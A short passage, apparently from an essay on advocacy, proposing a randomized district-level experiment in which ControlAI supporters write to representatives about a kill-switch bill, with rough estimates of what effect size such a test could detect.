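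The role of constituents is the hardest to judge, because congressional offices don't publish counts of the calls they receive. Campaigns could test it with the tools they already have. For two weeks, ControlAI could ask supporters in a random half of the 435 House districts to write in favor of the kill-switch bill, then compare how many representatives in each half became cosponsors. If 5% signed on in the districts it didn't contact, the test could reliably detect an increase to about 13% in the others. That eight-point increase is smaller than either effect Bergan found, but the test would probably miss an effect of two or three points.
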